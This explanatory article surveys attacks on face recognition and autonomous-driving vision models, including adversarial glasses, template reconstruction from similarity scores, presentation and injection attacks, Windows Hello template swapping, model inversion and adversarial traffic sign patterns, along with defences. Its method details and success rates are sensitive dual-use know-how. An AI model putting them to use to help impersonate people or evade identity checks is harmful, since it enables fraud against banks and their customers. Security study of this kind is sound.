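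Here *S* is the cosine similarity, and the two *y*s are the stored templates of the target and of the attacker. A realistic threshold is 0.52, close to what Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Breaking High Confidence* for two open-source matchers at a false match rate of one in a million.

Suppose a toy system uses two-number embeddings, with (1, 0) as the target's template and (0, 1) as the attacker's. Their similarity is 0. If a pair of printed glasses changes the attacker's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), he scores 0.6 against the target and gets in. He still scores 0.8 against his own template, so a watch list search would find him. To avoid the watch list, he needs an embedding such as (−0.96, 0.28), which scores only 0.28 against his own template.

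Avoiding recognition is usually easier than impersonating someone. The match threshold, a similarity of 0.52, corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees between embeddings, and unrelated faces are about 90 degrees apart. An impersonator therefore has to turn his embedding at least 31 degrees toward one particular person's template. Someone whose ordinary photograph scores 0.7 against his own template is already 46 degrees away from it, so he can avoid recognition by turning his embedding another 13 degrees in any direction that leads away from the template.

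### From printed glasses to Amazon's face service

The best-known early demonstration is in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues. They printed colourful patterns on spectacle frames and wore them in front of a camera. The network classified one of the male researchers as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images, while an attempt to pass as Colin Powell, the former US secretary of state, worked in about 16%. The researchers had white-box access and used the gradient methods described earlier. Their networks also chose from a fixed list of people, which makes them easier to fool than a system that accepts only matches above a strict threshold.

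Ten years later, Kim and colleagues attacked Amazon Rekognition, whose architecture and weights Amazon does not disclose. They enrolled photographs from public research collections and made 100 queries against each face, with each query returning a confidence score from 0 to 100. They then built an image intended to match the enrolled person. At a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, 92.8% to 96.9% of these images matched, depending on the collection. When they repeated an earlier attack with the same number of queries, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

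The method works because each score says something about the hidden template. After conversion to a cosine similarity, the score for query *i* is approximately

$$s_i = x_i \cdot y$$

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of the submitted face and *y* is the unknown template. In the toy system, a query with embedding (1, 0) that scores 0.6 and one with embedding (0, 1) that scores 0.8 reveal that the template is (0.6, 0.8). The attacker computes the *x*ᵢ on a substitute model, which is good enough because well-trained face models arrange faces in similar ways.

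A hundred queries cannot determine all 512 numbers of a real template, but a partial estimate can be close enough to match. Kim and colleagues chose query faces along the directions in which faces vary most. In a test that removed the other sources of error, the partial templates had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true ones, and more than 97% exceeded the threshold of 0.54. A second network then turned each estimated template into a picture of a face. The pictures did not look much like the victims to people, but some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the victim.

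Kim and colleagues also attacked open-source models, with thresholds set at one false match in a million. These are the results for the best-known of the three photograph collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild:

| Target | Attacker's access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, also used as the substitute | White-box | 76.8% |
| TopoFR | Black-box | 89.3% |
| SphereFace-R | Black-box | 84.9% |
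| ViT-KPRPE | Black-box | 32.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition, threshold 99 | Black-box | 92.8% |

The attack succeeded more often against two of the models treated as hidden than against the one the attacker knew completely. ViT-KPRPE, which differs from the substitute in its architecture, training data and training method, was the most resistant. Amazon's threshold is on a different scale, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others, but keeping the model secret did not prevent the attack.

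Access to the system's scores helped attackers far more than access to its weights. Paik and Hwang's MasterFace attack, which received only yes-or-no answers from the target system, was far less likely to get into any one account. A bank that returns only a yes or no therefore blocks the stronger attack, except from an employee or developer who can see the raw scores. Kim and colleagues also tested a model trained to arrange faces differently from the usual public models, and the success rate fell to 0.13%, but they used the same substitute model as before. An attacker who trained a substitute in the same unusual way might do much better, so this defence may depend on keeping the training method secret.

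All these images went directly to the software, with no camera or liveness check in between.

### Avoiding recognition by a real camera

Adversarial patches that help a person avoid recognition have begun to work on commercial cameras. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) presents a system that takes a person's photograph and returns patches to display on a smartphone. The system creates the patches using substitute models, and they also worked on commercial cameras without access to the cameras' software. Holding a lit phone beside one's face would attract attention at a staffed gate, but much less in a crowd of people taking photographs.

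Other physical attacks use stickers, makeup, 3D-printed coverings or light projected onto the face. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), these attacks often need special equipment or a design calculated for one person.

Ordinary disguises can defeat face recognition. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, asked designers how they would avoid being recognised by a camera. The designers came up with 120 ideas without considering how the software worked. The researchers tried 50 in front of a live camera, and 19 prevented recognition. They developed these into seven disguises and tested them on 14 people in a corridor, a hall and an entrance gate. Recognition was already poor in the corridor and hall, so they used the gate for a larger test with 39 people.

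If a system often misses people who walk past normally, an adversarial pattern can appear to work when it does nothing, so the system's usual miss rate is a useful check on claims about such patterns. Petrelli and colleagues cite a British police trial in 2018 in which only 8 of 42 matches were correct. In a 2022 police study, on a sunny day in London, the system identified 89% of the people it was supposed to find and missed about one in nine, even though they wore no disguise.

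### The noRecognition clothing project

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, an American security specialist, presented clothing patterns intended to hide people from surveillance cameras. A computer had generated and tested the patterns over the previous year. By his own count, he ran 31.7 million digital tests (ICTjournal, *Comment des T-shirts à motifs peuvent tromper la reconnaissance faciale*, 2026). *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that his project, noRecognition, raised $194,103 from 1,138 people in its first month.

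Swearingen used substitute models, but he also extracted models from real camera hardware, including the detector from a number plate camera made by Flock Safety, an American surveillance company. This gave him white-box access to a model the company had not published, much as the phone researchers gained access by copying models out of apps.

Most of the models he attacked do not recognise faces. Of the eleven, five detect people, four detect faces, and two turn faces into embeddings. A pattern that hides someone from a person detector may leave their face visible to a face detector. The camera also keeps recording, so an officer who knows where to look can still find the wearer in the footage.

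*DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on the amateur radio blog hamradio.my, reports that patterned clothing covering the whole body escaped a detector taken from camera firmware in 148 of 240 simulated tests, or 61.7%. The project also tests plain black clothing of the same shape, a sensible control meant to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body. A 61.7% escape rate is less impressive against video than against a single picture. If ten frames were independent, a person would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection in all of them. Successive frames resemble one another, so the real chance is higher, but one detection may be enough to trigger an alert.

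A pattern is harder to get working on real fabric, because the fabric folds as the wearer moves and a distant camera cannot resolve the fine detail. In June, testing printed fabric on physical cameras was still a goal, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026). Paganini's *Project noRecognition* (2026) called the results promising but reported "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". At the Def Con security conference, Swearingen demonstrated a pattern that hid a car from a camera, but a car's body panels don't fold, so this is weak evidence that a pattern would work on a T-shirt.

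Making one pattern that fools many models is also difficult. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for one pattern that works on many at once. A wearer usually doesn't know which model a camera uses, so keeping the model secret does help the operator here.

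Swearingen keeps his best patterns off the internet so that camera makers cannot train their models to resist them. He too is relying on secrecy, which will be hard to maintain because anyone who wears a pattern in public exposes it to cameras. Security expert Bruce Schneier worries that adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater", and he argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that nobody has reason to trust it without serious testing. Someone who takes risks at a protest because they trust such a shirt could be worse off than someone who wears a hat and a mask.

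### Photographs, masks and liveness detection

An impersonator can show the camera a photograph of the victim, a video on a screen, or a mask, without calculating anything. This is called a presentation attack, and Petrelli and colleagues point out that it requires no knowledge of how the system works.

Liveness detection has to stop him. Active checks ask for a movement, and passive checks look for signs of a false face in an ordinary picture, such as the texture of paper, the pattern of a screen's pixels or the edge of a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these checks, defines two error rates:

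$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of that type}} \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine users rejected as attacks}}{\text{all genuine users}}$$

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER stands for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack because an average would be misleading. Suppose a check accepts none of 100 photographs, none of 100 screens and 30 of 100 masks. The average error is 10%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will use a mask and succeed 30% of the time.

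The BPCER, the share of genuine attempts wrongly rejected as attacks, limits how strict a company can be. At a BPCER of 3%, a bank with a million genuine logins a day would reject 30,000 of them, and many of those customers would try again or call for help.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive attack-detection algorithms for NIST on ordinary two-dimensional images, with no depth or infrared data. Among the best results for simple attacks, one company's algorithm had an APCER (the share of attacks misclassified as genuine) near zero for printed photographs and screens, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*.

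Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms kept the share of rejected genuine users below 5% in that test, and it describes anything above 5% as unworkable in practice. In NIST's announcement, Ngan noted that no algorithm caught every type of attack. Combining several algorithms improved the results, so a company that can afford more than one has good reason to combine them.

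The US Department of Homeland Security later tested complete liveness systems under more realistic conditions. It allowed them to reject at most 3% of genuine users and published the results without the vendors' names. ID R&D then identified itself as the maker of a passive system that detected every attack and met the limit on both Android phones, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. This result covers only the attacks the testers brought. It is weaker evidence of how the system would withstand an attacker who has the liveness model, as the researchers who copied SenseTime's from phone apps did, and can practise on it until an attack passes.

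*Ghost Attack* (2026) shows how an attacker can fool the matcher and the liveness check at the same time. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage trick in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image so that it seems to float in front of the audience. The attack places a calculated image between the face and the camera without touching either. It fooled five face matchers and three liveness algorithms, though success rates varied by model. It also got past four programs designed to detect morphs, which are blends of two people's faces. All five matchers were open-source, so the experiment doesn't show how often the attack would defeat a hidden commercial system.

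Depth sensors and infrared cameras add information that a photograph lacks. A depth sensor measures the shape of the object in front of it, so a face shown on a flat screen is rejected however good the picture is. Most phone and laptop screens give off almost no near-infrared light, so a face displayed on one does not appear in an infrared image. Neither defence depends on keeping a model secret. A good mask may still get past both, because it has the right shape and its material may resemble skin.

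Infrared helps less when the attacker alters his own face, because a real, warm, three-dimensional person is in front of the camera. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) used several small patches that people cannot easily see to attack models that match near-infrared images. Volunteers tested the patches both to avoid being recognized and to impersonate someone else. An infrared matcher is therefore not necessarily safe just because an infrared camera rejects screens.

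### Feeding false video behind the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with a video file or a live generated video. He does this by running the bank's app on a phone he controls or by logging in from a computer. The liveness check can't find paper texture or a screen pattern in a good fake, because nobody photographed a sheet of paper or a screen to make it.

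A recorded video fails if the app asks for an unexpected movement. A live face swap is harder to stop because it puts the victim's face on the attacker's head and follows the attacker's movements, including any the app requests. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers what attackers put in front of the camera, so a good result under that standard gives no assurance against injection, which bypasses the camera.

Better sensors don't help if the attacker can replace the sensor. In 2021 the security company CyberArk got past Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, with a device that Windows accepted as an infrared camera. The device sent an infrared image of the user. Because the image showed the right person, the researchers did not have to fool the matcher or reconstruct it. Microsoft released a fix that July.

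The most direct defence is device attestation. A protected chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is running approved system software and that the app is unmodified, and the bank's server checks the signature. The signing key stays in the chip, and the manufacturer can revoke it if it leaks. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle much better than hiding a neural network. But a bank that accepts logins from old phones or ordinary web browsers may have to do without attestation, and an attacker can choose the weakest device the bank allows. Attestation also cannot detect whether the camera is pointing at a screen, so the bank still needs liveness detection.

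Injection detection looks for evidence in the video itself. For instance, every camera sensor leaves a slight pattern of noise, which generated video may lack. Some apps flash a random sequence of colours on the phone's screen and check that the face reflects them at the right moments, so an attacker has to reproduce the lighting on a generated face almost instantly. Developers will have to keep updating these checks as generators improve. An attacker who obtains the detection model can also test videos against it before using them.

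### Replacing the template in Windows Hello

An attacker who can change the stored template can use his own real face to pass. The matcher and the liveness check work correctly, but the template belongs to the wrong person.

In 2025, researchers at the German security company ERNW showed that face recognition in Windows Hello for Business can be deceived, in a project funded by the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. According to Notebookcheck, a successful face match unlocks a cryptographic key stored on the computer, and the key then proves the user's identity to the company network. A database record links the face to the key, and someone with administrator rights on the computer can change that record.

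The first version of ERNW's attack, which Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) calls "The Face Swap", exploited the link between identities and templates. By the Black Hat conference in August, the researchers could also read and replace the template. Insinuator reports that an attacker can enrol his face on one computer and move the resulting template to another. He doesn't need to know how the matcher calculates the template, because Windows calculates it when he enrols.

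This attack requires administrator rights, which makes it less alarming, since someone with those rights can already do a lot of damage on that computer. But the victim's key may give the attacker access to company systems they could not otherwise reach. The attack is a serious problem if an administrator of the whole network has ever used face login on the same machine.

Microsoft's defence is Enhanced Sign-in Security, which keeps the templates and the matching in an area isolated from the rest of Windows. Even an administrator cannot simply edit the templates there. Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* points out that not every computer supports it, because it needs suitable hardware.

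### Three frauds

Criminals have mostly chosen the simpler methods. In 2021 the South China Morning Post reported on two men whom prosecutors in Shanghai accused of deceiving a government tax system's face check. The men bought high-resolution photographs and personal details, then used software to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. They used a modified phone to supply these videos in place of the camera's signal, which is called an injection attack. This was years before convincing face-swap software became widely available. They used the identities to register a shell company, which issued fake tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan, or $76 million.

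Hong Kong police described a similar fraud in 2024, according to CNN. Criminals used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts between July and September 2023. On at least 20 occasions, they got past face recognition with generated faces that imitated the people on the cards. The police arrested six people.

In 2022, federal prosecutors charged a New Jersey man over an unemployment benefit fraud of about $2.5 million. He had made false driving licences that combined photographs of himself, sometimes in a wig, with other people's names. ID.me, a company that checks identities for government agencies, compared his selfies with the licences. The faces matched because both were his, so even a perfect face matcher would have made the same decision. The failure was in accepting the false licences as genuine.

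None of these accounts mentions the fraudsters knowing anything about the face recognition model or trying to learn about it. They needed photographs, identity documents or a modified phone. Three cases that ended in arrests or charges don't rule out more technical attacks, which may be harder to notice. But hiding the model would not have stopped the frauds in Shanghai or Hong Kong if a bank still accepted video from any device.

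## Recovering faces, training data and driving records

The men accused in Shanghai bought photographs of their victims. An attacker who cannot get a photograph may be able to produce one from the face recognition system, either by searching the model for a face it learned in training or by turning a stored template back into a picture. Cars raise a different privacy problem because they and their makers keep records of where people have been.

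### Searching a model for a face

Model inversion reconstructs training data, or the likeness of a person in it, from a model or its outputs. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) traces the idea to Fredrikson and colleagues, who inferred sensitive genetic traits from a medical model in 2014. A year later, the same group recovered recognisable faces from models that output a confidence score for each identity.

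Suppose a model recognises 500 employees and gives a confidence for each one. An attacker who wants to know what employee 212 looks like starts with a random face, reads the confidence for 212, and keeps changing the face to raise it. If he changes the pixels freely, he usually ends up with an unrealistic image that the model happens to score highly. Current attacks therefore search only among pictures that a face generator can produce. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, write the search as

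$$z^* = \arg\min_z \left[ L_{\text{id}}(T(G(z)), c) + \gamma L_{\text{prior}}(z) \right]$$

The generator *G* turns a list of numbers *z* into a face, and *T* is the target model. The first term is small when *T* gives the face a high confidence score for person *c*. The second term keeps the face realistic, and γ sets its weight. The result is a typical likeness of the person and is seldom a copy of any one training photograph.

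An attacker with the weights can calculate how to change *z*, while one without them has to rely on the model's answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, ran both kinds of attack on the same publicly available face models. They counted an attack as successful if a second model, trained on the same people, also named the target as its first choice. The table shows the best result of each kind, using the more helpful of two image generators:

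| Target model (training photographs) | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (VGGFace2) | 98% | 74% |
| Inception (VGGFace2) | 100% | 90% |
| VGG16 (VGGFace) | 100% | 81% |
| Inception (CASIA) | 86% | 65% |
| SphereFace (CASIA) | 73% | 59% |

Hiding the weights lowered the success rate by 10 to 24 percentage points here. With the less helpful generator, the rate for ResNet-50 fell much further, from 100% to 44%. Success also depends on the attack used. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* notes that black-box attacks with image generators can do better than white-box ones, and in Li and colleagues' tests the best black-box attack on the VGGFace2 Inception model beat the weaker of the two white-box attacks.

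Black-box inversion has also become cheap. Earlier attacks needed 80,000 to 120,000 queries to recover one person's face, while Li and colleagues needed about 3,500. Commercial services charge roughly a tenth of a cent per query, so the cost per person falls from around $100 to about $3.50.

Hiding the model helped more when the model also had other protection. Li and colleagues also attacked models trained with one of four defences against inversion. The stronger white-box attack still succeeded 35% to 94% of the time, but their own black-box attack succeeded only 6% to 31% of the time.

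All these experiments used models that output a confidence score for each person in the training set, which most deployed face matchers do not. Developers discard that part of the network after training, as Öztürk and Marcel (2026) explain in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*. The rest of the network turns any face into an embedding, so an attacker has no score to raise for any particular person. High success rates in this research are therefore weak evidence that someone could extract training faces from a bank's matcher.

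### Why the success rates are disputed

The usual way of scoring these attacks may count too many successes. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) examined reconstructions that did not resemble the target. In one test, the second model accepted 89% of them as the target, compared with under 1% of unrelated real photographs. The search had produced adversarial examples that transferred from one model to the other. Such a picture might get an impostor past a matcher, but it does not reveal what the victim looks like.

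Researchers have also been underestimating the leak because their attacks are too weak. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the target models and image generator the same and changed only how the search measured progress and how far it moved at each step. The attack's success rate against an undefended model rose from 82% to 97%. Against a model protected by negative label smoothing, a training method that had looked very effective, it rose from 11% to 69%.

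Zhang and colleagues found that this defence had looked so good because it makes the model highly confident about almost any face, so the search reaches a high score early and stops far from the target. When they softened a defended model's scores by dividing them by a constant, which does not change who the model recognises, the attack's success rate rose from under 30% to 84%. Anyone who has the weights can do the same, so this protection depends partly on hiding the model.

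Negative label smoothing is also a poor defence for a watch list. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known people, the model protected by this method accepted nearly 98% of strangers.

Zhang and colleagues prefer MixUp, which trains a model on blends of two photographs and their labels. In one test, it cut the success rate of a standard attack from 86% to 11% and lowered accuracy by less than two points, without making the model overconfident about strangers. But Smith and colleagues adapted their attacks and raised the success rate against a MixUp model from 26% to 67%. They used a different set of photographs, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but MixUp's advantage now looks much smaller.

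Smith and colleagues also found that models which resist adversarial examples tend to leak more about the faces they were trained on. These models rely more on features that people can see, such as the shape of a face, which are the features an attacker wants to reconstruct. A company that makes its model more resistant to adversarial examples may therefore have more reason to keep the weights private.

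Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers is a weak defence because an attacker can convert them back, as Guyomard and colleagues did with Google's. Liu and Zhu's 4-bit palmprint model, designed for privacy, cut a black-box attack's success rate from 54% to 26% but lowered recognition accuracy from 99.0% to 96.6%.

### Testing whether someone was in the training set

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular person's data. It could show that a company used someone's photographs without permission, though it does not reveal the photographs themselves.

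The test works even on a matcher that returns only embeddings. Because training pulls each person's embeddings together, people from the training set tend to form tighter clusters than strangers do. The tester submits *k* photographs of the person and averages the similarity of every pair:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here the *e*s are the embeddings. If three photographs give pairwise similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the average is 0.75. The tester concludes that the person was in the training set if the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

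Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 face recognition models to measure how well this works. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen person from the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. A useless test would give 50%. For models trained longest on 1,000 people, the result was close to 100%. For models trained on 100,000 people, it was only 68% to 80%, even when they combined four measures of the cluster's shape. Two of the four also require knowledge of the training settings, so the combined test is grey-box.

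Commercial developers have good reason to train on many people, because this makes the matcher more accurate. Training on many people also weakens this test, while training for longer strengthens it.

The choice of outsiders can make the test look better than it is, because side-on photographs form looser clusters whether or not the person was in the training set. For models trained on 100,000 people, Öztürk and Marcel calculated that using outsiders with such photographs could add 26 points to the result, while training itself had contributed only 21 points above chance. An auditor should compare people whose photographs come from the same source.

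An average of this kind is also of little use for judging how safely one can accuse a company of using a particular person's face. Researchers now prefer to report how many members a test finds while wrongly flagging very few outsiders. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) limits the share of outsiders wrongly flagged to 1% and 0.1%, and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this approach to the legal question of whether somebody is reasonably likely to single a person out.

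If the scores of training-set members and outsiders follow bell curves of equal width, a test with a result of 80% finds roughly 13% of members when it wrongly flags 1% of outsiders, while a test with a result of 68% finds about 5%. If one in every 100 people tested was in the training set, then among 10,000 people the better test would correctly flag 13 of the 100 members and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 outsiders, so almost nine in ten of its positive results would be false.

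Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, point out that existing tests give little guarantee about the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong, and propose a method that limits it. A stricter limit means the test will miss more of the people whose photographs are in the training data.

Access to the model's internal calculations may make it easier to tell whether a photograph was used in training. Öztürk and Marcel cite a white-box test that reached up to 90% accuracy on individual photographs, though accuracy alone doesn't show how many people it would wrongly flag when their pictures weren't used. Hiding the model and its embeddings makes all these tests harder, both for snoopers and for people trying to find out whether a company used their pictures.

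### Turning a template back into a face

Stolen templates are a more practical source of faces than the model. A template contains enough information for a matcher to recognise a face, and that can be enough to reconstruct an image of the face. Companies often store templates instead of photographs because a list of 512 numbers looks anonymous, and *DiffMI* (2025) notes that many systems treat such lists as safe to store and send.

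The attacker first collects public photographs, runs them through the target system and records the embeddings. He then trains a decoder, a network that does the reverse and turns an embedding into a picture. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, used 70,000 photographs for this. Part of the training reduces the difference between the original template *t* and the template *t̂* that the system calculates from the reconstructed face:

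$$L = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} (t_i - \hat{t}_i)^2$$

Here *d* is the number of entries, normally 512. Other parts of the training make the picture look like the original. The decoder draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately, adds the skin, and combines them into a whole face.

Shen and colleagues compared the reconstructed faces with other photographs of the same people, at a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000. ArcFace, which had produced the templates, accepted 95% of them. ElasticFace, a matcher that was not used to train the decoder, accepted 94%. A template stolen from one company could therefore help an impostor get past another company's system.

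The rates were much lower on AgeDB, a collection with large age differences between photographs of the same person. ArcFace accepted 33% and ElasticFace 25%, so an old template may be less useful than a recent one. A threshold of one in 1,000 is also looser than the one in 10,000 that NIST suggests for a phone, so these figures probably overstate the danger to a strict system.

An attacker can also use an existing image generator. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to convert the target's embeddings into ones that a public face generator accepts. After training, producing a face took under three seconds. Four other face recognition systems accepted an average of 84% of the faces made from one model's templates, with individual rates from 66% to 99%. The systems' threshold allowed one false match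 in 100, which is even looser.

Han and colleagues got similar results, 83% to 84%, against three systems designed to protect privacy by hiding visual details of the photograph before recognition. A fourth system was somewhat more resistant, at 68%. These systems protect the image that goes into the model, but the embedding that comes out still identifies the person.

Keeping the weights secret seems to make little difference once a template has leaked. Kim and colleagues list four earlier white-box attacks that succeeded 95% to 96% of the time at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and three black-box attacks that reached 94% to 98%. The methods differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results show no clear advantage from having the weights.

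The black-box attacker needs the embeddings of his own photographs, which a service that returns only a yes or no does not provide. He also needs a stolen template, which usually means breaking into a database. He needs neither if the service returns exact similarity scores. Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon Rekognition estimated each template from 100 such scores.

A reconstructed face is only a picture, so an attacker who wants to log in with it has to get it past liveness detection or bypass the camera and feed the image directly into the system. But the attacker could also use it to search social media and identify the people in a stolen gallery that contains no names.

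### Making a template replaceable

A bank can replace a stolen password but not a customer's face. Even if the bank switches to another face matcher, the new one may accept a picture reconstructed from an old template.

Cancelable templates address this by combining each embedding with a secret that the system can replace. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the secret were a 90-degree rotation, the enrolled embedding (0.6, 0.8) would become (−0.8, 0.6), and the system would store only the rotated version. At login, the customer's new embedding, (0.8, 0.6), would become (−0.6, 0.8). The two rotated embeddings have a similarity of 0.96, the same as the originals. If the stored template leaks, the bank picks another rotation and the stolen template no longer matches.

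The secret is short, different for each person and replaceable, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The protection fails if the thief steals both the secrets and the templates. The bank can keep each secret on the customer's phone, but a customer who loses the phone then has to enrol again.

Real schemes use transformations that are harder to undo than a rotation. Han and colleagues tested three of them against their reconstruction attack:

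| Protection | MobileFace | Three other systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 67–91% |
| MLP-Hash, one secret for everybody | 82% | 55–72% |
| PolyProtect | 50% | 6–15% |
| SlerpFace | 79% | 8–15% |

The figures are the shares of reconstructed faces that each system accepted. MLP-Hash did badly, but Han and colleagues gave all users the same secret, while its designers intended each user to have a separate one. PolyProtect, tested with separate secrets, did much better. However, MobileFace, a compact matcher, accepted half of the reconstructed faces in the PolyProtect test, so an attacker could target the weakest system that the victim uses.

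Splitting a face template between several servers gives it only limited protection. Han and colleagues reconstructed faces from less than 30% of the numbers in each template, and ArcFace accepted about a third of the reconstructions.

Encrypted comparison is the other main approach. Homomorphic encryption is too slow to run a whole face model on most phones, but it is more realistic for comparing two finished templates, which takes only about 500 multiplications. Searching a gallery of a million people takes about 500 million multiplications, and each encrypted one is far slower than an ordinary one, so the method suits logins better than watch lists. Han and colleagues say that encryption and some older transformations require a lot of computation and make recognition less accurate, but do not measure either effect.

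Encrypting or rotating templates does not stop an attack based on similarity scores, because a system that correctly compares the protected templates produces the same scores as it did with the originals.

### Recordings and routes from cars

A driving model has no output for a particular person, so an attacker cannot search it for somebody's face in the way described above. The more obvious privacy risk comes from the data the car and its maker store. Camera recordings can show a driver's home, passengers and passers-by. A list of parking places can reveal where someone works, worships or sees a doctor, even without a name.

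The Technical University of Berlin group that hacked Tesla's Autopilot computer recovered a video that the car's previous owner had deleted, according to Gelo (2023) in *Tesla’s Autopilot hacked by German students*. They got the video from the computer's storage, without analysing a neural network. Their access let them extract any user data on the computer, as Halfacree reports in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*.

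Deleting a file often only marks its space as free, so the contents remain until something overwrites them. The hacker in the Benavides case found his evidence among data marked for deletion. A car maker could encrypt each owner's recordings with a separate key and destroy the key when the car changes hands. This would keep the recordings unreadable even if everyone knew how the system was built, provided nobody had already copied the key.

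A maker's servers can expose far more people at once. In December 2024 the German magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club revealed that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible in cloud storage. The data included precise locations for about 460,000 of them. Cariad had misconfigured its systems. The leak involved no attack on a driving model, so the locations would have been just as exposed whether Volkswagen published its neural networks or kept them secret.

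The surest protection is to collect less data and delete it sooner, but this can conflict with safety. Tesla's crash snapshot helped a jury reconstruct what Autopilot had detected before Naibel Benavides Leon died. Deleting such records quickly would protect drivers' privacy but deprive people injured in crashes of evidence. Routine location histories are easier to give up, because investigators seldom need to know where a car was parked months before an accident.

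## Making a driving system misread the road

An attacker can try to change how a car drives by placing something in its surroundings that the car will misread, without touching the car or its software. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception. Most used recorded data or a simulator, and only some included physical tests.

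The setting matters because a printed pattern has to work from changing distances and angles, and in changing light. Attackers therefore look for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[ L(t(x, \delta)) \right]$$

Here δ is the pattern, *x* is the scene, and *L* is the model's loss, which the attacker wants to raise. Each *t* is one way the pattern might appear to the camera, such as smaller, tilted or in shade, and 𝔼 is the average over these views. The pattern is optimized only for the views the attacker simulated.

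### Hiding a real sign

Eykholt and colleagues were the first to test this on traffic signs, according to *The Outline of Deception* (2025). They misled sign-classification networks by sticking printed black and white shapes on signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) repeats the attack on a real Speed Limit 35 sign, with two printed bars covering about 19% of it. Four classifiers each labeled four photographs, and 10 of the 16 labels were wrong, even though the researchers had not used those classifiers to calculate the bars.

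The furthest photograph was taken from only 4.6 metres away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. Classifying a sign is also easier than what a car must do, because the car must first find the sign in the scene.

Altered signs had more limited effects in tests with moving cameras. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers drove a test vehicle towards an altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second model in the same vehicle, which traces the outline of each object, still found the sign because the researchers had calculated the pattern for the detector alone. In *AdROD* (2026), a camera approached a patched stop sign on a private road from 20 metres away, and the patch had no effect until the camera came closer. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that a car breaks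 a traffic rule only if its detector misses the sign over many frames.

Hiding a sign is harder than creating a false one because the hidden sign must go undetected in every frame, while a false sign can need only one detection. Suppose the car's camera captures ten independent frames of a sign. A patch that hides the sign in 90% of frames hides it in all ten only 35% of the time. A false sign that fools the detector in 10% of frames is detected at least once 65% of the time. The difference is smaller in practice because real frames are not independent and many systems wait for several detections before they accept a sign.

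### Creating a false sign

An attacker can also put a false sign in more places, such as on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt, without altering real signs.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but like a particular traffic sign to a detector. They designed the attack with full knowledge of a model. The printed patterns succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across different distances, angles, lighting and sign types, about 3.6 times as often as an earlier attack that also used an image generator. The patterns transferred well among seven open models and worked on two commercial systems.

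A second problem with the earlier attack is that, in a test by Ma and colleagues, 68% of volunteers recognised its patterns as traffic signs. If people also read a pattern as a stop sign, it is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial example, and a detector that labels it a stop sign is arguably working correctly.

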